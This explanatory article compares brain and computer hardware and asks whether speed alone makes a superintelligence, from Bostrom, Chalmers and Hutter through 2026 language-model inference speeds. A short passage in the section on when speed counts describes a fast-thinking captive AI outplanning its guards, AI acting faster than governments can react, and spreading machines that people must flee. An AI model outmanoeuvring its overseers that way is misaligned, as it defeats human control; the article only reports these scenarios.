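# Faster hardware as a route to greater intelligence, and how close the human brain is to the best possible computer

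## The two claims and the machinery they compare

Brains and digital computers both process information, but their parts work at very different speeds. A nerve cell, or neuron, rarely produces more than a few hundred electrical pulses a second, while a transistor, the tiny switch used in computer chips, can turn on and off billions of times a second. Writers on machine intelligence have argued since the 1950s about what this difference implies, and two of their claims lead to opposite conclusions.

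One claim is that faster hardware could raise general intelligence well past the human level. A machine that thought exactly as a person does, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about half a minute. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who has written on the subject since the 1990s, uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a machine that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.

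The other claim is that the brain is already close to the best computer that physics and engineering allow, so engineers who match it will have little room to improve on it. Jacob Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* (2022) states this claim most fully, rating the brain on energy, size, speed, the economy of its circuits and the amount of data it needs to learn. "Near-optimal" has meaning only relative to a measure and a set of constraints. An organ could use close to the least possible energy per operation for its size and still perform each operation far more slowly than it could.

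The two sides agree on most of the facts. Cannell accepts that computers run about a million times faster than neurons, but he argues that an engineer who had to fit the brain's memory into the brain's power budget would probably choose slow parts too.

### Neurons, spikes and synapses

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divides a typical neuron into a cell body, branching dendrites that receive most of the incoming signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside the cell, which maintains a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called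 a spike, travels down the axon to the tips of its branches.

Each tip ends at a synapse, the junction with another cell. A thin gap separates the two cells, and at most synapses the signal crosses it chemically. The arriving spike lets calcium into the tip, which can trigger the release of messenger molecules stored there. These drift across the gap and bind to receptors on the far side, opening channels that shift the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size of that shift in a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with the past activity of the two cells, and much of what a brain learns is stored in these changes, so synapses are used for both memory and calculation.

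This is the core of the textbook account. Carlsmith lists half a dozen other ways signals may pass through the brain, including direct electrical junctions between cells and gases that diffuse from one cell to another. He also stresses how little anyone understands about how the brain processes information.

After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for one or two milliseconds, and for three or four it needs an unusually strong stimulus to do so. From these recovery times, *Neuron firing rates in humans*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that gathers evidence for AI forecasts, infers a maximum of roughly 250 to 1,000 spikes a second. Typical rates are far lower, because spikes use energy and the brain has little to spare. The group estimates from the brain's energy budget that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 2 times a second. Electrode recordings tend to give higher averages,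 but they miss neurons that seldom fire, which may be 90% of the total. The speed of a neuron can therefore mean either its maximum rate, in the hundreds of spikes a second, or its average rate, which is closer to one.

The human brain is usually said to have 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced this figure to a 2009 study of only four male brains. A second laboratory applied the same method to the brains of five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Goriely concludes that the data support only a range of 61 to 99 billion.

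Synapses are harder to count. Carlsmith finds that most estimates fall between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵, or 1,000 to 10,000 for each neuron. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* gives a narrower range, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴. It starts from the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 20 billion neurons with some 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10¹⁴ in total. The neocortex fills about 80% of the brain's volume and uses 44% of its energy. Dividing the total by the volume share gives the low end of the range, and dividing it by the energy share gives the high end.

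The brain runs on about 20 watts, which *Learning Principles for Overcoming Non-ideal Factors in Brain* (2026) likens to the power of a dim light bulb. That is very little power for a computer, but a lot for an animal. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that the brain makes up 2% of a person's weight and uses 20% of the calories the body burns at rest.

### Transistors and clocks

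A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. A voltage on one of its terminals controls whether current can flow between two others, so the output of one transistor can switch the next. Engineers wire transistors into circuits that add, compare and store numbers written in ones and zeros. A modern AI chip holds tens of billions of transistors.

Most chips keep these circuits in step with a clock, a signal that ticks at a fixed rate. During the interval between ticks, called a clock cycle, the transistors settle into a new state, and the next tick starts the following step. Engineers state clock rates in hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. At 2 gigahertz (GHz), or two billion cycles per second, a cycle lasts half a nanosecond, and the simplest kind of processor carries out about one instruction in that time. The brain has no master clock, and its neurons fire when their inputs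 drive them to.

Comparisons between the two kinds of hardware involve such large numbers that people state them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of ten, two is a factor of a hundred, and six is a factor of a million. The unit also suits rough estimates. The difference between 61 and 99 billion neurons in a brain is about a fifth of an order of magnitude, and few arguments in this field are precise enough for that to matter.

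### Bostrom's comparison

The best-known version of the hardware comparison is a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that lists ten advantages he expects digital minds to have, five of them in hardware. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage.

| Hardware property | Human brain | Electronic computer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons peak at about 200 Hz | Processors run at about 2 GHz |
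| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres a second along an axon | Light speed, 300 million metres a second, over optical links |
| Number of components | Somewhat under 100 billion neurons; skull size and energy supply set the limit | Can fill a warehouse or more |
| Storage | Four or five chunks in working memory; about a billion bits long-term, on one estimate | A cheap smartphone holds about a hundred times that long-term figure |
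| Reliability and lifespan | Noisy parts; tires within hours and decays over decades | More reliable parts that do not tire |

The figures in the first row differ by a factor of about ten million. Cannell's gap is smaller, a factor of a million, because he assumes a top rate of 1,000 Hz for neurons and compares it with a 1 GHz clock. The figures in the second row differ by a factor of about two and a half million.

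Bostrom uses signal speed to calculate how large a mind can be if any two of its parts must be able to exchange a question and an answer within 10 milliseconds. A signal then has 5 milliseconds for each leg, and at 120 metres a second it covers 60 centimetres. A biological brain that meets this requirement can therefore be no larger than a sphere 60 centimetres across, which has a volume of 0.11 cubic metres. For an electronic system, Bostrom gives a limit of 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. That corresponds to signals at roughly 70% of light speed, which is about what glass fibre allows. Cannell points out that the fastest axon signals cover about 10 centimetres in the shortest interval between spikes, and electrical signals cover about the same distance in one clock cycle, so each kind of machine can send a message across something the size of a brain in about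 one of its own time steps.

The other five advantages are in software and don't depend on the speed of the hardware. Programmers can edit a digital mind and copy it, and the copies can share a goal and swap memories. Designers can also add special-purpose modules for work such as engineering, much as evolution gave people one for vision.

### Serial and parallel work

Bostrom uses the first row of the table to infer how the brain must work, and his inference depends on the difference between serial and parallel computation. Searching a million photographs for one face is parallel work, because a million searchers with one photograph each would finish almost at once. Working out where a billiard ball will be after its hundredth bounce is serial work if one follows the ball from bounce to bounce, because each calculation needs the result of the one before. More hardware would speed up the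 photograph search but not this billiard calculation, which needs faster hardware or a better method.

A neuron that fires at most 200 times a second needs at least five milliseconds per spike, so a chain of such neurons, each waiting for the one before, can complete at most 200 steps in a second. Bostrom gives a lower estimate, that nothing the brain does in under a second can use much more than a hundred sequential steps, "perhaps only a few dozen". Yet people can recognise faces and understand sentences within a second, so the brain must spread the work across a huge number of cells acting at the same time. Nautilus' *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient* gives the example of returning a tennis serve, which uses both serial and parallel processing. Information passes in series from the eye to the brain, then to the spinal cord and the muscles, while in the eye the moving ball excites many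 retinal cells at once.

Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by average firing rates and gets between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arriving at synapses every second. According to Bostrom, the brain lacks fast serial processing, which would help with the many highly useful algorithms in computer science that do not split easily into parallel parts. He expects that a mind combining this with the brain's style of pattern-matching would do many kinds of thinking far more efficiently.

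### Where the claims came from

The argument that the brain must work in parallel because its parts are slow predates Bostrom. John von Neumann, the mathematician for whom the standard serial computer design is named, compared neurons with vacuum tubes, the switches of his day, in work published in 1958. As *Von Neumann on the brain* (2015) recounts, his figures implied that a serial machine built from parts as slow as neurons would need eons for calculations that the brain performs routinely.

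Later writers used the comparison to predict when machine intelligence would arrive. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, estimated how many operations a second would equal a brain and then asked when computers would reach that number. Bostrom did the same in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998). He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec had got 10¹⁴ by starting from the computation that robot vision needs to do the retina's job and scaling it up to the whole brain. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 managed 1.5 × 10¹². On the trend of the time, Bostrom expected the best machines to reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between about 2015 and 2024. Hardware kept to that schedule. Carlsmith puts Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer of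 2020, at about 4 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second. He adds that a fast enough computer does not by itself produce machine intelligence, because someone must still create the software, and training an AI system takes far more computation than running it.

The comparison can be used to predict when human-level machines will arrive, but the speed claim concerns what happens afterwards. *How smart could a superintelligence get?* makes this claim on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. It compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire a hundred times a second. Even on the deliberately generous assumption that a machine needs a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one spike, it calculates that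 the machine could think 10,000 times faster than a human. The calculation covers the information a spike passes on but omits the work of determining whether a neuron fires, which the page argues is unlikely to need a much longer chain of steps.

The idea of a limit on intelligence was first applied to brains. *The Limits of Intelligence* describes how extra brain cells use extra energy, and quotes the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian's guess that adding them brings diminishing returns. Cannell's essay applied the idea to machines. In late 2021, Yudkowsky had estimated that the brain was about six orders of magnitude away from the thermodynamic limits on computation. Cannell, who later wrote that Yudkowsky was "completely out of his depth", answered that the gap was about one order of magnitude for an organ of the brain's size. He argued that reliable signals, long wiring and the arithmetic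 that synapses perform all use far more energy than the minimum for a single bit.

Few readers could check the essay's physics. In 2023 an admirer, puzzled that it had drawn so little discussion, offered a reward in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. Critics replied with posts that included *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Published estimates still vary enormously. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain's power use for computing and communication at 1.26 times the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing information. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts the brain about a million times above that limit.

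Forecasters care which figure is right because it affects takeoff, their term for the period after machines match people. Cannell reasons that if the brain falls six orders of magnitude short of what physics permits, hardware could improve about a millionfold beyond the human level. He estimated that this would take perhaps two decades at the rates of progress of the time, or much less if the machines themselves sped up the work. If the brain is already near the practical limit, most of the possible gains will be gone by the time engineers match it, and takeoff will be slower.

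## Whether thinking faster is the same as being more intelligent

Bostrom's hardware table supports a claim about speed, but it may not support one about intelligence, because his own definitions separate the two. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) quote these definitions from his 2014 book in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*. A speed superintelligence only has to do what a human mind can do, but faster. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". A collective superintelligence is made of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. Trazzi and Yampolskiy need the distinction between speed and quality because they propose limiting an AI's hardware as a safety measure, and a machine limited to human speed could still be qualitatively far smarter than people.

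Speed can be measured on a scale, unlike the quality of a mind. A person whose mind ran ten times faster would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, remarks that it is not obvious what multiplying the quality of a mind by ten would mean.

Sixteen years earlier, in a mailing-list post titled *FAQ* (Bostrom, 1998), Bostrom had used a simpler pair of terms. He called a human-like brain run at an accelerated clock speed "weak superintelligence" and kept "strong superintelligence" for an intellect that is also better in kind, though he added that the distinction might not be clear-cut. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had already distinguished weak from strong "superhumanity" in the same way. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence concerned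 only the weak kind.

### A fast human, a fast dog and a slow genius

If engineers copied a person's mind into a computer and ran it a thousand times faster than the original, the copy would do 2.7 years of thinking each calendar day, and the outside world would seem to it a thousand times slower. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces a passage from Bostrom's book about even faster minds. Bostrom writes that at 10,000 times human speed, a mind could read a book in a few seconds, write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and watch a dropped teacup fall to the carpet over several hours. (The fall would seem to take closer to one hour, since a cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table.) At a million times human speed, he writes, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

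If the copy and the original person have the same information and no time limit, they should answer a question equally well. If the answer is due tomorrow, the copy can give the one the original would have reached after 2.7 years of study, which may be far better than the original's answer after one day.

Vinge's example of a dog is less ambiguous. "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" he asked. At a million times normal speed, those thousand years would pass in under nine hours, and few people would expect the dog to gain human insight from them. Bostrom agreed in 1998 that no amount of speed makes a dog's brain equivalent to a human one. Vinge allowed that the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but the rewiring would improve the quality of the mind rather than its speed.

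The dog example proves less about people, who may be above a threshold that dogs are below. A person can follow written instructions, and with enough paper and time could work through any computer program by hand, including the program of a better mind. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, doubts that so young a species has already passed every important threshold of this kind. One argument that it has is that every future technology people can now imagine seems within reach of human abstraction. He doesn't find this strong evidence, and it is unsurprising, since people are the ones imagining these technologies.

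The opposite case is a machine whose insight exceeds ours as much as ours exceeds a dog's, but which takes a month to reply to each remark. By Bostrom's definition it is not a quality superintelligence, because it is slower than a human mind. In 1998 he denied that the scientific community is a superintelligence for a similar reason, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. Yet if engineers ran the slow machine a million times faster, it would reply in under three seconds and would qualify, even though its thoughts would be the same. Large organisations already work a little like this. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a shop that may spend months devising procedures for handling theft, so that an employee can act on them in seconds.

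### Chalmers's speed explosion

The speed claim becomes more dramatic when fast minds work on making faster hardware. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls the result a speed explosion. He traces the argument to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who published it in 1985, and quotes a short version that Yudkowsky wrote in 1996. It has four premises:

1. Processing speed doubles every two years and will go on doubling indefinitely.
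2. Machines with human-level intelligence take over the design of processors.
3. These machines run on the processors they design, so faster hardware makes them faster designers.
4. Each doubling takes two years of the designers' own working time, however little calendar time that occupies.

The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers then work at twice human speed, fit the next two years' work into one, and double their speed again. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three. After n doublings, the time elapsed in years is

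2 + 1 + 1/2 + … + 2/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ)

This total approaches four years but never reaches it. After ten doublings, the designers are about a thousand times faster, and a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, they are a million times faster, and two minutes remain.

The series cannot literally continue to the end, because the twentieth generation of processors would have to go from idea to working chip in two minutes. Chalmers accepts that relativity, quantum mechanics or a finite supply of energy would stop the process, but he thinks the human brain is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. Cannell disagrees with him about energy.

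Short of those limits, the argument depends mostly on the premise that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each doubling takes r times as much work as the one before. Each calendar interval is then r/2 times the previous one, and for r below 2 the intervals add up to 4/(2 − r) years. If r is 1.5, the total rises from four years to eight. If r is 2, every doubling takes two calendar years, as it did when humans did the work, and there is no explosion.

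The argument also assumes that the whole two years is thinking time. If manufacturing adds a fixed month to each generation, speed eventually doubles about once a month, which would still be startling, but it never becomes infinite in a finite time. Processing speed must also mean serial speed here, because extra chips allow more designers to work but don't make any of them think faster. Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that serial speed had grown very little since 2004.

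Chalmers assumes that a gain in speed with no other relevant change is not a gain in intelligence. He treats the speed explosion as logically independent of the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. A speed explosion would still make an intelligence explosion happen sooner, because faster machines take less time to design their successors. In his example, each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent. Twenty generations would multiply intelligence by 6.7, on whatever scale one uses. This would take 40 years if every generation took two years, but less than four if each took half as long as the one before.

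### Hutter's inside and outside observers

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, agreed with most of Chalmers's analysis but asked who would notice an intelligence explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he imagines a society of software minds, whom he calls insiders, living in a virtual world while ordinary humans watch from outside.

Suppose all new computing power goes into running that whole world faster, including both the minds and their surroundings. An insider's thoughts speed up, but so do her clocks and her colleagues, so she notices no change within her world. If she has a window on the real world, the people there appear to slow down, but they look no less intelligent. If the speed-up follows a course like that in Chalmers's sum, an endless future for the insiders fits into a finite stretch of real time, and the world in the window appears to slow gradually to a halt.

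The outsiders see the insiders accelerate. For a while, the outsiders can record events and replay them in slow motion, with a growing lag. Eventually their recorders cannot keep up, and they can measure only coarse statistics. Hutter adds that a society has good reasons to compress its information, and that perfectly compressed information looks like random noise. The outsiders therefore see something like noise, while the insiders experience progress at a normal pace, so neither group observes an explosion of intelligence.

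Using the new computing power to add more insiders, each as limited as before, does not clearly help either. A larger society may invent more per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent it is.

His conclusion changes when an agent speeds up and its surroundings do not. The agent receives less new information per thought but has longer to reflect on each piece, and it makes more intelligent decisions as measured in its surroundings' time. Speeding up the surroundings has the reverse effect. The agent has more information for each decision and less time to digest it, like someone whose slow colleagues start answering immediately.

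Hutter's reply to the speed explosion is therefore strongest when the fast society neither trades nor competes with slower people. In another of his scenarios, the computers spread outwards, turning more and more matter into hardware, and the outsiders can only flee. They might not recognise what they were fleeing as intelligence, but they would still lose. The reply also doesn't challenge Chalmers's arithmetic. It rules out inferring that a society which speeds up without limit must also be getting more intelligent, an inference Chalmers had carefully avoided.

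### A definition of intelligence without a clock

Hutter doubts that anyone can settle the matter without saying what intelligence is. He and Shane Legg define it as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) puts this into mathematics. An environment, in their sense, is any computable task that gives an agent observations and rewards and receives actions in return. The score of an agent π is

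Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment, which is at most one, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. Scores lie between zero and one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run, gets the highest possible score. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the theoretical limit of superintelligence.

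The formula has no term for time. Agent and environment take turns, and the environment waits for as long as the agent needs. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out that two agents that act identically get the same score even if one requires infinitely more computation. A person therefore gets the same score as a copy of themselves running a million times faster, and the slow genius scores higher than both. *Universal Intelligence* defends the omission partly on the grounds that people do not normally judge a thing's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. It also argues that if limited resources are an unavoidable part of reality, a definition need not mention them.

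Limited resources do affect the score if the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. A driver who is still thinking when the car reaches the junction has in effect chosen to do nothing. If every second of real time counts as a turn, and a mind that is still thinking passes its turn, the fast copy no longer acts like the slow original and scores higher wherever delay is harmful.

Other researchers include speed in the definition of intelligence, but those who design tests for AI disagree about whether to do so. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) gives speed 10% of its total score, divided among ten skills such as reading and simple arithmetic, with a well-educated adult as the standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) does not count speed as a cognitive faculty, because speed depends partly on hardware and networks, but recommends measuring it across all the faculties. A system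 that fixes a programming bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours.

Hutter's measure also implies that intelligence has an upper limit, so faster hardware can raise it only so far. In a world of only noughts and crosses, a player could learn perfect play and then gain nothing from faster hardware. Perfect play also exists in chess, but finding it by searching every line to the end of the game takes more computation than is practical, so faster hardware keeps bringing a player closer to it. Hutter doubts that humans are near the limit for the real world, though he cannot rule it out. If they were, machines could surpass them only in speed and available information.

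### The case for returns on speed

People in the twenty-first century can do things that nobody in the eleventh imagined, and Yudkowsky thinks the obvious explanation is time, meaning the chance for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine. He calls this resource "serial causal depth" and argues that more workers cannot replace it. The chipmaker Intel has not doubled the pace of new chip generations by hiring twice as many researchers, which suggests that its most valuable discoveries depend on earlier ones.

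Computers have great serial depth, meaning they can carry out many steps one after another. If people had talked nonstop for the past 150,000 years, making one remark every five seconds, the conversation would now contain about 10¹² consecutive remarks. A single 2013 processor could carry out about 10¹⁴ consecutive steps in a day, though Yudkowsky concedes that each step is far simpler than a remark. In a field such as pure mathematics, where he thinks the speed of thought is almost the only limit on progress, a mind that used this depth well could very quickly make centuries' worth of discoveries that build on one another. Particle physicists would gain much less because they have to wait for accelerators.

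Yudkowsky nevertheless gave up the idea of a speed explosion, in which fast minds keep building faster chips. At seventeen he used to ask what would happen once computers that doubled in speed every eighteen months were doing the research. By 2013 he no longer expected faster hardware to be a key ongoing factor in an intelligence explosion, because building a chip factory is slow and an AI could get quicker returns by improving its algorithms or spreading onto existing hardware. He still thought that incredibly fast thinking would probably arrive at some point, since processors already carry out serial steps so quickly.

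Loosemore and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel rely much more on hardware in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They call human-level general intelligence 1H and ask whether machines could get from there to 1,000H, where they would make discoveries a thousand times as fast as people do. Deeper thinking could provide part of the increase, but it is hard to engineer and may have limits that nobody understands. Loosemore and Goertzel consider faster hardware more "mundane and reliable". An AI that found its own software too difficult to improve could move to faster chips instead. Unlike Chalmers, they count the result as greater intelligence, because human-level thinking achieves more when it runs a thousand times faster.

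They write that in a 1,000H world, an AI could go from school physics to the theory of relativity in a day. At a thousand times human speed, a day contains 2.7 years of uninterrupted thought. That might be enough for an Einstein but would do much less for a mediocre student, so the example assumes exceptional intelligence as well as speed.

Falling back on hardware also works only if machines can still be made much faster. Loosemore and Goertzel argue that they can, because the parts of a brain exchange signals only about once a millisecond, and they regard a thousandfold gain from silicon as a conservative estimate. That estimate holds for a machine that copies the brain's slow steps one for one. But Yudkowsky considers the possibility that the first advanced AI might need a large fraction of the world's computing power and still think slowly. It would then have to wait for better chips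 or find better algorithms, though he adds that clumsy algorithms would leave more room for improvement.

### When speed counts as intelligence

Extra speed makes a mind more capable when it has limited time to answer. This matters most against rivals, who act while the mind is still thinking. A fast mind does not need deeper ideas than its rivals if it can finish before they respond. Vinge imagines a captive who thinks a million times faster than its guards, and so can spend three years planning its next remark while a minute and a half passes for them. Yudkowsky thinks the main policy questions include when an AI will start to act faster than individuals can react, which takes seconds or minutes, and faster than governments can, which takes weeks or months.

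Speed also matters in serial work, such as a long proof in which the result of each step determines what to try next. *Superintelligence 5* concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, but the group cannot match the fast mind's speed on a single line of thought.

The distinction between speed and intelligence is less clear for tasks that would take longer than a human lifetime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI systems could put the equivalent of a million years of study into a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. A single mind would have to run 200,000 times faster than a person to do that much work in five years. Bostrom's speed superintelligence does only what a human mind can do, but it is unclear whether a human mind "can" carry out a search that takes 10,000 years. No person could finish it, but a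 mind running a million times faster could do so in less than four days, so speed alone appears to make an impossible task possible.

A faster mind has more thoughts over its lifetime only if it also lasts longer in its own time. A mind running at a million times human speed that aged after 80 years of its own time would be finished in 42 minutes, having had no more thoughts than anyone else. Vinge expected a sped-up human mind to burn out within weeks of outside time, although at a million times human speed even three weeks would give it more than 50,000 years. Speed also adds little to many searches, because the work grows too quickly as they go deeper. A chess player has about 30 legal moves each turn, so a program that checks every possibility multiplies its work by about 30 for each further move it looks ahead, and a machine a million times faster sees only about four moves further.

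## How fast present machines think

The clock in a modern chip ticks about ten million times as often as a neuron can fire, yet no existing AI system thinks ten million times faster than a person. In August 2026, OpenAI began offering a few customers a fast version of GPT-5.6 Sol, then its most capable model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) reports speeds of up to 750 tokens a second. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. At that speed, a 2 GHz clock ticks 2.7 million times between tokens. Each token takes that long because it requires hundreds of steps in a row, most of which involve waiting.

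### One token, step by step

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. To produce a token, the computer converts the text so far into lists of numbers and runs them through the layers in order. Each layer multiplies the lists by its weights and passes the result to the next. The last layer's output gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again at the first layer. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the computer normally can't start computing a token until it has picked the previous one.

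Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, is small by present standards, but its design is public. It has 70 billion weights in 80 layers. Each layer contains four multiplications that must be done in sequence, which makes 320 dependent steps per token. Each token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in all, which Nvidia's H100, a widely used graphics processor (GPU), could do in 0.14 milliseconds.

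Fetching the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. The processor has very little room for them, so they are stored in separate memory chips beside it and must be read again for every token. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes, and an H100 reads at most 3.3 terabytes a second. A single H100 can't hold the whole model, but if it could, each token would take at least 42 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would be idle for more than 99% of that time.

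Operators fill the idle time by batching in other people's requests. The processor can use each set of weights it reads to work on one token for each of about 300 users before the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. The chip then produces about 7,000 tokens a second, but each user still gets only 24. Batching makes tokens cheaper without speeding up any one chain of thought, because the 300 conversations run in parallel. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) reports that Zhuang and colleagues found that raising the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 48 on an earlier Nvidia chip cut the cost by a factor of 2.6.

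Long conversations add to the data that must be read besides the model's weights, because the model stores intermediate results for all the earlier text and reads them for each new token. For Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, these results take up 36 gigabytes at 100,000 tokens. Each conversation has its own results, so batching can't spread this reading across conversations.

### Why more chips stop helping

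An operator can make a model run faster by dividing it among several chips, so that each reads only a fraction of the weights. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how much faster this can make it. Ege Erdil wrote the paper at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

Dividing the weights also divides the results. After each of the 320 steps, every chip has only part of the answer, and the chips must combine their parts before any of them can continue. In Erdil's simplest version, each exchange involves about √N of the N chips, because the operator cuts the tables of weights along both rows and columns. The messages go round a ring of these chips twice, at one microsecond per hop. For Llama 3 70B, the time per token in milliseconds is

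42.4/N + 0.64(√N − 1)

where the first term is reading and the second is communication.

| Number of H100s | Reading (ms) | Exchanging (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.4 | 0 | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 155 |
| 26 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 234 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 162 |

Beyond 26 chips, extra hardware makes the model slower, however much the operator spends. A microsecond is 2,000 ticks of a 2 GHz clock. Light travels 300 metres in that time, far more than the gap between neighbouring chips, so most of the delay must come from the equipment and software that handle the messages. Better engineering could presumably reduce it.

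Erdil's full model has four limits:

- **Arithmetic:** the time the chips spend multiplying and adding.
- **Memory bandwidth:** the time they take to read the weights and the stored conversation.
- **Network bandwidth:** the time they need to send each other their results, which grows with the amount of data.
- **Latency:** the fixed delay in starting each calculation or exchange, however little data it involves.

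A chip can calculate while it reads, so the model counts only the longer of those two times and adds the other two to it. Latency matters most when the text is short and the operator wants speed. On H100s, each exchange takes at least 6.8 microseconds and each calculation takes about 4 to launch. Over 320 steps these delays add up to 3.5 milliseconds, which would keep Llama 3 70B below 290 runs a second even if reading and arithmetic took no time. *Inference economics of language models*, Epoch AI's shorter account of the work, reports that one common method of exchange is even slower, taking 30 microseconds to combine a single byte.

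In the simple model, speed rises only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so chips that read memory eight times faster produce tokens twice as fast. Chips made by the company Groq read up to 24 times faster than an H100, but its service was only two or three times as fast as the best Nvidia-based one. Speed also falls with roughly the square root of model size, so a model 100 times larger runs about ten times slower. Erdil calculates that the best possible speed for Llama 3 70B rose from 105 tokens a second on Nvidia's V100 to 152 on the H100, two generations later.

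### What speed costs

Without latency, eight times as many chips could finish each token in a quarter of the time, at twice the cost per token, and an operator could repeat this indefinitely. In practice, extra speed costs much more. To go faster, operators have to shrink their batches, which reduces the data that chips exchange but leaves fewer users to share the cost of reading the weights. Willison (2026), a programmer who tests new models on his blog, reported that in February 2026 Anthropic offered its Claude Opus 4.6 model at 2.5 times the usual speed for six times the price. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a price list for a later model, lists fast mode at double the usual price and work that can wait at half.

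Some customers evidently find faster output worth paying for. Erdil assumed that a token's value rises with some power of its speed, and found that a power of about three best explained the speeds companies chose to offer. At that power, a token that arrived twice as fast would be worth eight times as much. The estimate is a rough guide at best, because it was inferred from 2024 prices and an assumed formula.

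Speculative decoding gets around the rule that each token must wait for the last. A small, fast model guesses the next several tokens, and the large model then checks all the guesses in one run, which is possible because existing text can be checked in parallel. The software keeps the guesses up to the first rejection, replaces the rejected token and continues from there. A correction to the probabilities ensures that the text is statistically the same as if the large model had written it alone. Erdil finds that this can double a large model's speed at about the same cost if each guess has an 80% chance of acceptance.

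### The fastest systems of 2026

People speak at about 150 words a minute, or about 3.3 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, GPT-5.6 Sol writes about 225 times faster than a person talks and would finish a 90,000-word novel in under three minutes. The standard version runs at a fourteenth of that speed, which is still about 16 times faster than speech.

| System | Tokens per second | Multiple of speech |
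|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 225 |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | 290 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,200 | 360 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on a Taalas chip | 17,000 | 5,100 |

The Opus figure comes from *The Sol Also Rises*, a newsletter article on Sol's launch, and the last two come from Willison. Codex-Spark is a smaller version of one of OpenAI's programming models. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is much larger, with a trillion weights. VentureBeat (2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens a second in May, 6.7 times faster than the next-fastest service, which used GPUs.

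Ultrafast Sol and the fast version of Kimi both run on hardware from Cerebras. Chipmakers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but Cerebras makes each chip from an entire wafer, about the size of a dinner plate. This leaves room for 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip, next to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Er (2026), in *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, explains that the weights stay in this memory permanently, and each token's data flows through them from layer to layer and wafer to wafer. A GPU has to move the weights to its arithmetic units. Talpade (2026), in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, puts a wafer's memory bandwidth at 5,400 times that of a current Nvidia GPU.

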